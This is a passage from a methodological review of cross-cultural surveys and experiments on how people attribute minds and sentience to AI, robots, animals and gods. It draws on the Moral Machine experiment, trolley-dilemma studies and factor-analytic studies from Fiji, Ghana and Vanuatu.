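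Mentalization means explaining behaviour by beliefs, wishes and goals. Humanization means placing something in or near the category of human beings, and spiritualism means attributing a soul or spirit to it. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner stops at the top of the stairs and turns back. An owner who says that it noticed the drop and wanted to avoid it is mentalizing. An owner who feels that the machine is practically one of the family, but has no theory about what it noticed, is closer to humanizing.

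In two studies, Spatola and colleagues gave participants from various cultures tasks and questionnaires about these three tendencies, animism (the belief that spirits exist in all material things), and the cognition, emotion and intention they saw in robots. A three-level model fitted the answers, with animism related to the three tendencies and the tendencies related to how much mind people attributed to robots. In the second study, Westerners' perception of robots depended more on humanization, while East Asians' depended more on mentalization. The researchers describe the Western view of the mind as more anthropocentric, meaning that it treats minds as belonging to humans first.

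The finding is about how people form their views of robots, so it does not show that either population sees more mind in robots overall. The links between levels are correlations between answers, which fit the idea that an animist culture makes people more inclined to see minds in machines but cannot establish it. Both studies were also about robots, which have bodies, at a time when few people had spoken to a capable chatbot.

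Even so, the distinction affects how to read the ten-country ratings. If Japanese respondents can see a chatbot as thinking without seeing it as like a person, a "humanlike" item will miss more of the mind attribution in Japan than in Germany, and the low Japanese score would be partly due to the wording. Comparing countries on the "conscious" item would avoid this problem but raise another, which is how to translate "conscious" into nine languages.

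### Changing the chatbot instead of the country

In their second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested how people in the same population respond to a more humanlike chatbot. They recruited 400 people each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Within each country, everyone used the same language and presumably much the same response style, so neither could explain differences in how people responded to the versions of the chatbot.

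The team tested four versions of a chatbot, varying its design and sociability separately. In one design, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name, wrote informally and replied at uneven speeds. In the other, it had a robot emoji and gave prompt, neutral replies. The more sociable versions were warm and curious about the user, while the less sociable ones were factual and focused on the task. All versions ran on GPT-4o, and all participants knew that they were talking to a language model.

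The version that was humanlike in both respects scored 0.39 points higher on the "humanlike" item than the version that was humanlike in neither. Ratings of consciousness, intelligence and competence did not change significantly. People can thus find a chatbot more humanlike without finding it more conscious, so a measure of how humanlike it seems is a poor substitute for a measure of how conscious it seems. However, GPT-4o is sociable even in its plainest form. If most participants already rated the plain version as conscious, as in the first experiment, the consciousness ratings had limited room to rise.

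The most humanlike version scored significantly higher on anthropomorphism in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the abstract describes the effect as reliable in every country. These results don't show that Egyptians respond differently from Germans. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of 0.4 standard deviations or more, and the overall effect was roughly 0.3. Even if the true effect were the same everywhere, about two of the six countries would be expected to fall short of significance.

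The same goes for the results on trust and engagement, which the researchers call exploratory at the country level. Overall, people sent more messages to the most humanlike chatbot, but they did not trust it more in a game where they could send it up to 100 points, worth real money. The points sent were tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to return. In Brazil, humanlike design was associated with more engagement and more stated trust. In Japan, a chatbot with a humanlike design but a factual manner made people less trusting, less willing to use it again and less inclined to see it as a friend.

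The Japanese result fits poorly with the common view that Japan's culture is open to machine minds, which writers often support by citing its Buddhist funerals for robot dogs. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that people familiar with humanlike machines may be quicker to notice when a machine's humanlike behavior is only imitation, but this is a guess that the experiment did not test.

### Believers and sceptics in Global Dialogues

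The Collective Intelligence Project gathers public views on AI from far more countries. Every two months it holds structured online discussions, called Global Dialogues, with people from over 70 countries. Zarinah Agnew, its research director, reports that 36.3 percent of 1,023 participants had experienced moments when AI seemed "genuinely conscious or understanding".

Participants could answer yes to this question without believing that AI is conscious. They might have felt that a chatbot understood their problem, or had a strange moment that they dismissed the next morning. The share of participants who believe that AI is conscious may therefore be much lower than a third.

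Agnew also gives scores for cultural divergence, 0.327 among the sceptics and 0.239 among the believers. She suggests that culture or religion may shape scepticism, while the experience of AI as conscious may be more universal once people are open to it. The post does not include a formula for the score. The most obvious measure, how much each group's share of respondents varies between countries, cannot be the one used, because it always gives the same result for both groups when a question has only two answers. If 20 percent of people in one country and 60 percent in another had felt that AI seemed conscious, the believers' shares would differ by 40 points, and so would the sceptics' shares of 80 and 40 percent.

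If each score were the spread divided by the average share, the smaller group would have the higher score. The believers are the smaller group, but their score is lower (0.239, compared with 0.327). The scores must therefore measure something else, such as how differently people in each group answered other questions or explained their views. Until the project's method is clear, the gap between the scores is weak support for any claim about religion or universal experience.

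Agnew reports that Arabic-speaking regions categorically reject AI consciousness while Southern European ones remain open to it. These regional findings need similar care, because 1,023 people spread over 70 countries is fewer than 15 per country on average. Even a region with 50 participants would have a margin of error of about 14 points, and the post does not describe how the project recruits participants. In the ten-country study, Egyptians were in the group that found the chatbot more humanlike. Both results could be true, since a devout person might find a chatbot humanlike and still be certain that it has no soul. The results could also differ because the samples were small and included different kinds of people.

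Participants also judged which behaviours would convince them that an AI was conscious. Spontaneous questions that suggested curiosity would be somewhat or very convincing to 58.3 percent, learning and adaptation over time to 54.3 percent, and talk of its own goals to 49.5 percent. Statements of empathy were lowest, at 36.5 percent. As in the ten-country experiments, people gave weight to the system's behaviour, but here they were predicting their own reactions. In the second of those experiments, a chatbot that asked social follow-up questions and showed more warmth did not get significantly higher ratings for consciousness.

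### Why optimism is a poor substitute

The largest international polls about AI have much better coverage, but none of their main findings is about whether AI has a mind. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers excitement, nervousness, work, environmental harm and advertising in 32 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) uses Pew Research Center's survey of 37 countries and covers awareness, jobs, inequality and trust in regulators. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) summarizes the results of Gallup's poll, also of 37 countries, on optimism, use, trust and worry.

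Enthusiasm for AI is not a reliable indicator of belief that AI is sentient. A farmer in Punjab may be delighted with an AI that forecasts rain without thinking it is alive, and a nurse in Lyon may be horrified because she believes chatbots are beginning to feel.

Countries' levels of concern about AI also do not consistently match how humanlike their respondents rated the chatbot. *How People Around the World View AI*, Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, found that about half of Americans and half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. On the "humanlike" rating, however, the United States was in the low group with South Korea, and Brazil was in the high group. In the AIMS series, Americans became more worried about AI between 2021 and 2026, but their belief in sentient AI barely changed.

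Optimism about AI is hard to compare between polls because the results depend a good deal on whether respondents can report mixed feelings. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that positive feelings outweighed negative ones in 34 of Gallup's 37 countries. In the median country in Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent chose a third option, equally concerned and excited. Ipsos found that almost equal numbers were excited and nervous, and these were often the same people.

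Pollsters' explanations for national differences in attitudes to AI have little to do with machine minds. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, describes what Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to fear more for the future. Ipsos found more enthusiasm in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. It attributes new attitudes to AI partly to older attitudes about economic, political and social conditions. Pew Research Center found that people more enthusiastic about AI were generally more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. If attitudes to AI in a country depend mainly on its job market and people's faith in government, they are almost no evidence of whether people there think a chatbot can feel.

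These organisations can, however, reach people outside online panels. For its 2025 survey, Pew interviewed people by telephone in 13 countries and in person in ten more, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Adding a question about AI sentience to such a survey would cost little. It would also reach many people who know little about AI. Only 14 percent of Indians and 12 percent of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about it, compared with around half of people in Japan, Germany, France and the United States. Some respondents would be forming an opinion for the first time during the interview, based on the interviewer's wording.

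## The Moral Machine experiment as a model for global surveys

International polls have included few questions about AI minds, and studies of AI minds have sampled few people in each country. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reached far more people, collecting 39.61 million decisions in ten languages from 233 countries and territories. The decisions were about how self-driving cars should behave in a crash, but anyone planning a worldwide survey of belief in AI sentience would face many of the same problems.

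### What visitors to the website saw

The team opened its website in June 2016 and analysed the decisions made up to December 2017. Visitors saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course or swerve, and somebody would die either way. Visitors answered the question "What should the self-driving car do?" by clicking on one of the two outcomes. After 13 dilemmas they received a summary of their choices, which they could share with friends. About 2.3 million people took part and made some 17 decisions each.

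A program composed the dilemmas from 20 characters, among them a baby, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Six of the nine attributes under study concerned the victims:

- humans or pets
- more or fewer of them
- young or old
- male or female
- fit or overweight
- high or low in social status

Each session included two dilemmas for each of these attributes and one entirely random dilemma. In every dilemma, the program randomly varied the other three attributes, which concerned the situation: whether the car had to swerve to spare a group, whether the group was in the car or on the road, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Together, the attributes allow about 26 million different dilemmas. Studying so many attributes at once takes far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect, so the team built something like a game and hoped it would spread.

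### From choices to preferences

For each attribute, the team calculated an average marginal component effect. This is the difference in how often visitors spared groups with one version of the attribute versus the other, averaged over everything else that varied.

Suppose that visitors see 1,000 dilemmas with children on one crossing and elderly people on another. In 500 of them the children have the green light, and visitors spare the children 450 times. In the other 500 the children are crossing on red, and visitors spare them 300 times. Overall, visitors spare the children in 75 percent of the dilemmas and the elderly people in 25 percent:

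effect of being young = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

The traffic lights don't bias this result, because each group has the green light equally often. If the children had been crossing on red in 900 of the 1,000 dilemmas, visitors with the same views would have spared them only 630 times, and the effect would have been 0.26. The real website showed some kinds of dilemma more often than others, so the team weighted the decisions to correct for this.

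The effect for age was 0.49. Because visitors had to spare one group or the other, this means they spared the younger one about three times in four. The effect for letting the car stay on course was only 0.06, which means visitors chose that option about 53 percent of the time.

An average effect doesn't show how many people hold a preference. An effect of 0.10 in favour of fit characters could mean that every visitor leans slightly towards them, or that one visitor in ten always spares them and the other nine ignore fitness.

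### Shared preferences and three clusters

The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were most inclined to spare the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were less inclined to spare the criminal than the dog.

Personal traits made little difference to people's preferences. Awad and colleagues divided the 492,921 people who completed an optional survey by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and never found two groups with opposite preferences. Both men and women favoured sparing female characters, for example, but women did so more strongly.

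To compare countries, the team calculated all nine effects for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. It then converted each effect into a standard score, the number of standard deviations the country was above or below the average country. A clustering program started with each country as its own group and repeatedly merged the groups with the most similar scores until it had three large clusters.

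The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan and Taiwan but also Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preferences for the young and for people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster than elsewhere and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. The clusters hardly differed in their preference for pedestrians who obey the law.

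Standard scores can make countries look further apart than they are, because they measure how far each country is from the average relative to the spread among countries, even when that spread is small. If visitors spared the young in 70 percent of dilemmas in one country and 78 percent in another, the two countries could be at opposite ends of the scale even though visitors in both usually spared the young.

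The country results are also less precise than the total of 40 million decisions suggests. The largest national sample had 448,125 people and the smallest had 101. If those 101 people played one session each, they made about 200 decisions about age, so an effect of 0.49 would have a margin of error of roughly 0.12.

Even so, the differences between countries are at least partly real. Visitors in countries culturally more distant from the United States made choices less like those of American visitors, with a correlation of 0.49 across 72 countries. The ten-country chatbot experiments found a similar correlation, but one based on 72 countries is much less likely to be due to chance. Visitors were more lenient towards jaywalkers in countries with weaker legal institutions, and treated high-status and low-status characters more unequally in countries where incomes were more unequal.

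Awad and colleagues regard these correlations as a sign that the data are sound even though the respondents selected themselves. The correlations are somewhat reassuring, but self-selection could produce part of the pattern. In a poor country where few people are online, visitors to a research website are probably less typical of the population than in Sweden, so the makeup of the samples also varies with wealth and institutions.

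### What reweighting could repair

Around 70 percent of the visitors who gave their details were men, and most visitors had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The worldwide averages also depend on which countries the visitors came from, and the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France were among those that supplied the most. Awad and colleagues considered weighting countries by population or giving every country equal weight, which would make Luxembourg count as much as India. They concluded that each choice could be both defended and criticized.

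The Moral Machine researchers tested how much the sample's demographic skew mattered among the Americans who had completed the survey. They sorted these visitors into 300 cells by age, sex, income and education, then weighted their answers by comparing each cell's share of the sample with its share of the population in census data. If women over 60 on low incomes made up 4 percent of the population but 0.2 percent of the sample, each of their answers would count 20 times. The researchers left out 20 cells that had no visitors, which together covered less than 4 percent of the population.

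The reweighting made little difference. Only the weak preference for pedestrians over passengers changed much, and the five strongest effects kept their order.

This result offers limited reassurance because age, sex, income and education hardly predicted people's choices, so correcting for them could not change the averages much. Visitors may still differ from everyone else in ways that the survey did not record, such as an interest in technology or moral puzzles. Reweighting assumes that a retired American woman who played the game would answer like one who had never heard of it. The team acknowledged that this is a strong assumption, and that they would have to repeat the reweighting for each of the other 129 countries.

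For opinions about AI, the comparison of two American panels by Pauketat and colleagues is direct evidence against the assumption.

### The missing option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine website could not answer that a car should ignore who its victims are. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that this made people seem more willing to discriminate than they are. They randomly assigned 2,352 Americans and Britons to two groups. One group had to choose whom a car should kill, and 87.7 percent of them saved women over men. The other group could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9 percent did so.

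Both results can be accurate. Someone forced to choose between two victims, knowing only their sex, may choose by sex without wanting engineers to do the same. Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between black and white victims. The averages might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants cars programmed to discriminate by race.

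In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to the wording of Bigman and Gray's options. The first two mentioned killing, while the third, treating children and elderly people equally, did not and so sounded kinder, even though a car that treats them equally also kills them indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, in which the car decides whom to kill without considering personal features. On half of the questions, support for the equal option was 16 to 27 points lower than in the first study.

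The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after their 13 decisions. Each attribute had a slider, and the midpoint meant that the attribute should not matter. Among 585,531 people who used the sliders, the midpoint was the most common position for sex, fitness, swerving, and passengers against pedestrians, but not for age, lawfulness, the number of lives, or humans against pets. The two methods clearly disagreed only on social status, where visitors' choices had favoured high-status characters but their slider positions favoured equality.

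Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own forced choices, so the sliders are not an independent check. The team found much the same pattern among visitors who had moved the relevant slider, but they may still have left it close to where it started.

On sex, the two sides mostly agree. People favour women if they have to choose, but many would rather the car ignored sex. The two sides disagree mainly about age. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) returned to the question with 102 participants in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*. Because a car that ignores victims' traits still has to hit someone, their third option was always a definite rule: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Participants chose the impartial rule 90 percent of the time when the victims differed in sex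 and 74 percent when they differed in status, but only 41 percent when they differed in age.

| Third option when the victims are a child and an elderly person | Study | Chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Treat their lives equally | Bigman and Gray, first study | 77% |
| Decide without considering personal features | Bigman and Gray, second study | 61% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | Paulo and colleagues | 41% |

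The more exactly the option described what the car would do, the fewer people chose it. But the studies also had different participants, and a sample of 102 is small, so the wording may not explain the whole decline.

### Trolley problems in more than 40 countries

The same website had a "Classic" section with three older dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed answers from 70,000 visitors. In the first dilemma, a man can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five survive only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. In the third, he has to push a large person off a footbridge into the trolley's path. On average across countries, 81 percent approved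 of the sacrifice in the first case, 72 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third.

The three dilemmas ranked in the same order of approval in all 42 countries, though the percentage who approved of each sacrifice varied a good deal. A skewed sample is more likely to distort the percentages than their order. Three quarters of the visitors who gave their details were men, and three quarters were under 32. If such people approve of a sacrifice ten percentage points more often than others in every dilemma, all three percentages will be too high but their order will be correct.

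The study also shows that using one country to represent a region can be misleading. American participants approved of sacrifice much more than Chinese or Japanese participants did, as earlier research had found. But the United States was among the most approving Western countries, and China and Japan were among the least approving Eastern ones, so comparing them exaggerates the difference between East and West. Much of the older evidence that East Asians see more mind in robots comes from such comparisons.

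For *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*, Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) recruited 27,502 people in 45 countries, again grouped as Eastern, Southern and Western. In all three clusters, people found sacrificing someone less acceptable if the person doing it had to use physical force. The researchers found strong evidence in the Western cluster that force matters more when the victim's death is the means of saving the others than when it is a side effect, but the evidence in the other two clusters was inconclusive.

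The results may have been inconclusive because there were too few usable answers. The researchers' planned exclusions removed 80.6 percent of participants from the main analysis, mostly for already knowing such dilemmas. For the trolley version of this test, that left 2,971 people in the West but only 323 in the East. When the researchers put back those who knew the dilemmas, the evidence became strong in the South too, though not in the East. Confusion was a reason for excluding 19 percent of Eastern participants and 9 percent of Western ones, so the material may not have been equally clear everywhere.

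Some questions about self-driving cars produce much less cultural variation. Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, asked almost 11,000 people in eight countries how cars should distribute ordinary traffic risks among road users. They describe the preferences as "strikingly similar" between cultural zones. People may therefore agree about how much room a car should leave a cyclist even if they disagree about whether it should kill a child or a pensioner.

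### Website visitors as a standard for humanity

Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat their data as the final word on what societies want. Later studies that use the website visitors' answers as a benchmark for AI systems do not always repeat this warning. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures how far language models' choices are from the website's worldwide averages and treats a smaller distance as closer agreement with human moral preferences, although the visitors were mostly young men interested in self-driving cars.

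National figures have been reused in a similar way. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses scores for 117 countries as stand-ins for national moral preferences, to judge how robots should share out help. It rescales the scores so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the strongest gets 1. Respondents in a country that scores 0 for saving more lives may therefore still have spared the larger group most of the time.

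*SimBench* (2025), a test of how well language models can predict human answers, describes its respondents more carefully. It uses the choices of the 492,921 visitors who completed the survey, and it instructs the model to answer as a user of the Moral Machine website, which is an accurate description of those visitors.

A worldwide figure for belief in AI sentience would probably be reused in the same way. If it came from millions of respondents, few people quoting it would mention how those respondents came to take part.

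### Lessons for a survey of AI sentience

The drawings are the part of the experiment most worth copying. Visitors could open a written description of each dilemma, but many never did. When the team grouped countries using only the decisions of people who had not read the descriptions, it found essentially the same three clusters, so differences in how the translators described the characters cannot explain them. A drawing of a car about to hit a child needs little translation, but a survey of belief in AI sentience has to use words for concepts such as "subjective experience", which nobody can draw.

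A picture that tests belief in sentience is harder to find, because people have many reasons for choosing what to save. A website could show a burning house with a robot in one room and a cat in another, and ask which to save. Gray and colleagues asked a similar question in 2007. Someone might carry out the robot because it was expensive, or leave it behind because the manufacturer had a backup. Visitors to the Moral Machine were more willing to spare a dog than a criminal, though hardly any of them can have thought that criminals feel less than dogs.

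The Moral Machine provides no evidence about machine feelings. Participants chose what a car should do to people and animals, and no scenario involved the car's own interests. The optional survey included four questions about attitudes to machine intelligence, but the team did not use the answers in its article.

Researchers could also vary many attributes at once, as the Moral Machine did. They might show pairs of AI systems that differ at random in whether they have a body, remember past conversations or cry out when damaged, and ask which is more likely to feel pain. The average effects would show which features make people suspect sentience, and whether the same features matter in Brazil and Korea. This design could not measure how many people think that some AI can feel, because respondents who are sure that neither system feels anything would still have to pick one, so the survey would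 need to offer "neither" and "not sure" as answers. In the main AIMS sample of late 2024, 38 percent were not sure whether sentient AI existed, and a forced choice would have counted all of them as believers or sceptics.

A large number of visitors would not make up for the way they were recruited. Suppose that 20 percent of the world's adults believe that some AI is sentient, and that believers are twice as likely as others to visit a website about it. Believers would then make up a third of the visitors, and adding more visitors would make that estimate more precise but no closer to 20 percent.

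An open website could still be valuable alongside small random samples. If researchers put the same questions to 1,000 randomly chosen adults in each of several very different countries, they could measure how far the website's visitors differ from the public there. They could also check whether the difference is similar across these countries, which they would have to assume holds elsewhere to correct the website's figures for countries without a random sample.

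## How people in different cultures group mental abilities

Surveys about AI often ask about several kinds of feeling, such as pain, fear and joy, and average the answers into one score for experience. The average makes sense if respondents group these abilities together, so that someone who thinks a chatbot can feel joy usually thinks it can feel pain too. Gray and colleagues found that visitors to one English-language website grouped them this way. Other psychologists asked similar questions of people in Ghana, Vanuatu and Fiji and did not always find the same groupings.

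### Finding groups in simple answers

Few people have a ready answer when someone asks how the mind relates to the body. The psychologist Kara Weisman therefore asks easier questions, such as whether chickens ever feel sad, and infers people's views from the pattern of their answers. Sloat, in *The psychological concept that may change how you process your emotions*, describes the method. Suppose that one respondent rates four beings from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable):

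| | Gets hungry | Feels pain | Remembers | Feels love |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Beetle | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Ghost | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Phone | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

This respondent's ratings of hunger and pain are closely correlated (0.97). Her ratings of love correlate only weakly with those of hunger (0.33) and memory (0.26), because she thinks that a beetle gets hungry and a phone remembers, but that neither loves. For her, love belongs to a third group. Another respondent might give love the same ratings as pain, which would put it in the group of bodily abilities.

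Real studies have hundreds of respondents and around 20 abilities or more, which is too many correlations to sort by eye. Factor analysis sorts them by assuming that a few hidden quantities, called factors, lie behind all the answers. With two factors, the model is:

rating = (loading 1 × factor 1) + (loading 2 × factor 2) + noise

A loading shows how strongly an ability depends on a factor. If two abilities load 0.8 and 0.7 on the same factor and zero on the other, their ratings should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The program calculates the loadings that best reproduce the correlations in the data. The researchers decide how many factors to keep, often by checking which are stronger than random numbers would produce. They also choose the labels, such as "experience" and "heart", for the resulting lists of abilities.

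This is exploratory factor analysis, in which researchers look for groups without predicting them first. Statisticians use other methods to test whether two populations share the same grouping, which they call configural invariance.

The number of groups researchers find depends partly on which abilities they ask about. A questionnaire with no questions about emotions cannot produce a group of emotions. Ladak and colleagues mention rival models of mind perception with one, three and five dimensions, and some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between the lists of abilities. Gray and colleagues asked about 18 abilities, while *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life*, a study of how American adults think about young children's minds, asked about 60.

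### Emotions in five countries

Weisman and colleagues (2021) put such questions to 711 adults and 693 children aged 6 to 12 in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. They approached adults in public places such as bus stations and asked for five minutes of their time. They recruited most of the children through schools.

The beings included a rock, a cell phone, a beetle, a child and a ghost, according to UMass Amherst, where one of the researchers works. They seem to have included robots too, since Weisman explained the method to Sloat by asking what else people think a robot can do if they say it can feel happy. The team pooled the answers about all the beings, so the groups it found partly reflect views of machines, but people might sort the abilities of machines alone differently.

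In all five countries, both adults and children grouped thinking and remembering separately from bodily sensations such as hunger and pain. People might say that a chicken feels hunger and pain but has no memory, or that another being can remember but doesn't feel hunger. Earlier fieldwork in Madagascar suggests a similar division. According to Luhrmann, Vezo villagers talk as if upbringing alone makes a child who she is. Yet when the anthropologist Rita Astuti told them a story about an adopted girl, they expected her to resemble her birth parents physically but share the opinions of the couple who raised her.

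How people grouped emotions and social abilities varied much more. Adults in the United States, Thailand and China treated them as a third group, which the researchers called "heart". Adults in Ghana and Vanuatu had no clear equivalent. Those in Ghana grouped feeling love and pride with the mind, while those in Vanuatu grouped pride with bodily sensations and happiness with thinking.

The Chinese and Thai adults grouped emotions much as the Americans did, so the split does not follow the usual line between East and West. Religion does not explain it neatly either. *To Believe Is Not to Think*, from the same research project, describes the participants as overwhelmingly Christian in Ghana and Vanuatu, Buddhist in Thailand, religiously unaffiliated in China, and mostly either Christian or unaffiliated in the United States. The researchers link the Ghanaian pattern to a need to protect one's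 private thoughts from malevolent people, and the Vanuatu pattern to a need for social harmony. Both explanations are plausible, but five countries are too few to separate them from differences in schooling, wealth or language.

Children were most like the adults around them in separating mind from body, and least like them in how they grouped emotions. This suggests that people learn how to group emotions as they grow up, although some children may have understood the words differently.

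In *What the mind is*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2021) thinks that the list of 23 abilities may have exaggerated the cultural difference, because it included almost nothing about morality or understanding other people's thoughts. In American studies that included these abilities, they formed a strong group of their own, and emotions grouped more closely with experience. He suggests that the same might happen in Ghana and Vanuatu, where emotion and thought may have looked alike only because the questionnaire offered nothing to contrast them with. An earlier study in Fiji gives his suggestion some support, because its questionnaire did cover morality, and emotions there were still grouped with bodily abilities.

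### Three groups in Fiji

In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) compared two North American samples with two Fijian ones. The North Americans were 202 Canadian students and 186 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The Fijians were 214 Indo-Fijians (Hindus and Muslims of Indian descent) and 77 iTaukei (indigenous Fijians, all Christian). Everyone rated "most people" on 18 abilities adapted from Gray and colleagues' list, using a scale from −2 to 2.

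The North American answers formed two groups much like experience and agency, though joy was closer to agency. The Fijian answers formed three. Experience stayed mostly whole, with pain, hunger, fear, anger and pride together, but agency divided in two:

- **Agency-other**, which concerns social relationships: being aware, telling right from wrong, understanding others' feelings and, more weakly, remembering.
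- **Agency-self**: planning and thinking.

(The published table of loadings swaps these two labels.) Willard and McNamara suggest that the division reflects a view, common in the Pacific, that a mind exists partly in the relations between people. The correlations between the two kinds of agency fit this idea. They were 0.73 among the Americans and 0.53 among the Canadians, but 0.34 among the Indo-Fijians and close to zero among the iTaukei.

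The study can't show how the iTaukei group mental abilities. The 77 iTaukei participants, who were all the adults in the villages willing to take part, were too few for a separate factor analysis, so the researchers pooled their data with the Indo-Fijians'. The same three groups of abilities appeared when the iTaukei were left out, which means the finding is mainly about Indo-Fijians.

Even among Indo-Fijians, the third group, agency-self, could easily fail to appear in a new sample because it depends on only two questions. Planning (0.70) and thinking (0.40) were the only abilities that loaded on it above the researchers' threshold of 0.30. The researchers set the threshold low because the Fijian answers were less closely related to one another. For example, the loadings imply a correlation between fear and pain of about 0.49 in North America and 0.37 in Fiji. Willard and McNamara note that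 the weaker relationships may reflect unfamiliarity with questionnaires, or that Fijians may really see these abilities as less closely linked.

The survey method also differed, with research assistants reading the questions aloud in Fijian homes while most of the North Americans answered on a computer. To check whether this mattered, the team interviewed 47 of the Canadian students in person and found no significant difference in their average ratings. But factor analysis uses the correlations between ratings, which can differ even when the averages are the same.

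These results are also hard to compare with Gray and colleagues' two dimensions, which came from differences between characters, such as the frog and God. In Fiji, everyone rated the same being. Hunger and pain were grouped together because respondents who thought people especially prone to hunger also thought them especially prone to pain. The Fijian groupings may therefore reflect disagreements about human nature more than ideas about what counts as a mind.

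Willard and McNamara describe their work in Fiji as exploratory and had no strong predictions. Their findings are good evidence that two dimensions may not be enough to describe how people everywhere group mental abilities, but much weaker evidence that Fijians use exactly three.

### Different groups for gods

When Fijians rated God, their answers again formed three groups, but this time agency was a single group and experience split into two. One of these contained hope, embarrassment, anger, pain and pride, and the other contained hunger, fear and the desire for material things. The North Americans' answers about God formed roughly the same two groups as their answers about people.

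Willard and McNamara conclude that Fijians seem to group mental abilities differently depending on the kind of mind they are judging. If so, a survey team that knows how people in a country group human abilities would still have to check whether they group chatbots' abilities the same way.

Beliefs about which beings have feelings also differed within one religion. North Americans rated God very low on experience, while the iTaukei Christians rated God higher on it than human beings. The Hindus who attributed more social emotions to God were less likely to say that God has a physical body. Willard and McNamara had expected the opposite, because earlier research had found that drawing attention to people's bodies makes them seem more capable of feeling. An American might think a chatbot obviously feels nothing because it has no body, but that reasoning may be less convincing to someone who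 thinks of a god as bodiless and capable of anger.

Many Pacific societies, including the iTaukei, hold that nobody can know what is in another person's mind and that guessing is rude. Anthropologists call this belief opacity of mind. The iTaukei were still willing to rate the mental abilities of "most people", and those who rated people higher on experience also expected people to punish bad behaviour more. Willard and McNamara suspect that the reluctance might appear with questions about specific individuals. If so, iTaukei respondents might readily say whether machines in general can think but decline to say what ChatGPT thinks, and a pollster might mistake their politeness for uncertainty about AI.

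### Having feelings and having human feelings

Open questions can show distinctions that a rating scale misses. In *Children and adults across 15 countries believe in human uniqueness of mind* (2026), Neldner, Maurits and colleagues report interviews with 1,025 children and adolescents aged 4 to 17 and 190 adults from 33 urban and rural communities. Local interviewers asked whether animals have thoughts and whether they have feelings. They then asked anyone who said yes whether animals think or feel as humans do.

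The researchers sorted the answers into categories and estimated how a child of average age, nearly 11, would reply:

| | Thoughts | Feelings |
|---|---|---|
| Animals have them | 88% | 97% |
| They are the same as humans' | 9% | 65% |
| They are partly the same | 13% | 18% |
| They are different from humans' | 78% | 17% |

Adults agreed even more widely that animals have thoughts and feelings. In every community, an estimated 83 percent or more said animals have thoughts, and 94 percent or more said they have feelings. Adults were much more divided about whether animals' feelings are like ours. They were more likely to answer "the same" in 11 communities and "different" in 10.

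The agreement is probably somewhat overstated. The sample averaged fewer than six adults per community, and the statistical model pulled the estimates for such small samples towards the overall average, which makes communities look more alike. The division over human-like feelings may be overstated too, since the people who categorized the answers agreed much less on this question (0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on whether animals have thoughts or feelings at all (0.95).

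Different people would also count as believers in AI feelings depending on which of the two questions was asked. A 17-year-old in Java said of animals, "Maybe they feel in their own ways". Someone who thought the same of a chatbot would say yes if a pollster asked whether it has feelings, but might rate it as not very humanlike. Spatola and colleagues' work on robots raises the same problem.

However, the interviews can't show which other mental abilities people group emotions with. Neldner and colleagues chose the word "feelings" because it covers sensations and intuitions as well as emotions. Two communities could agree that animals have feelings even if one was thinking of pain and the other of love.

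### How people think minds develop

For *How Does the Mind Grow?* (2026), Xianwei Meng and colleagues asked adults in Australia, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States when each of 40 mental abilities first appears in a person's life. The abilities included feeling safe, telling right from wrong and, according to Rutgers' *In the Nature Versus Nurture Debate, Intuition Is a Common Denominator*, "being conscious".

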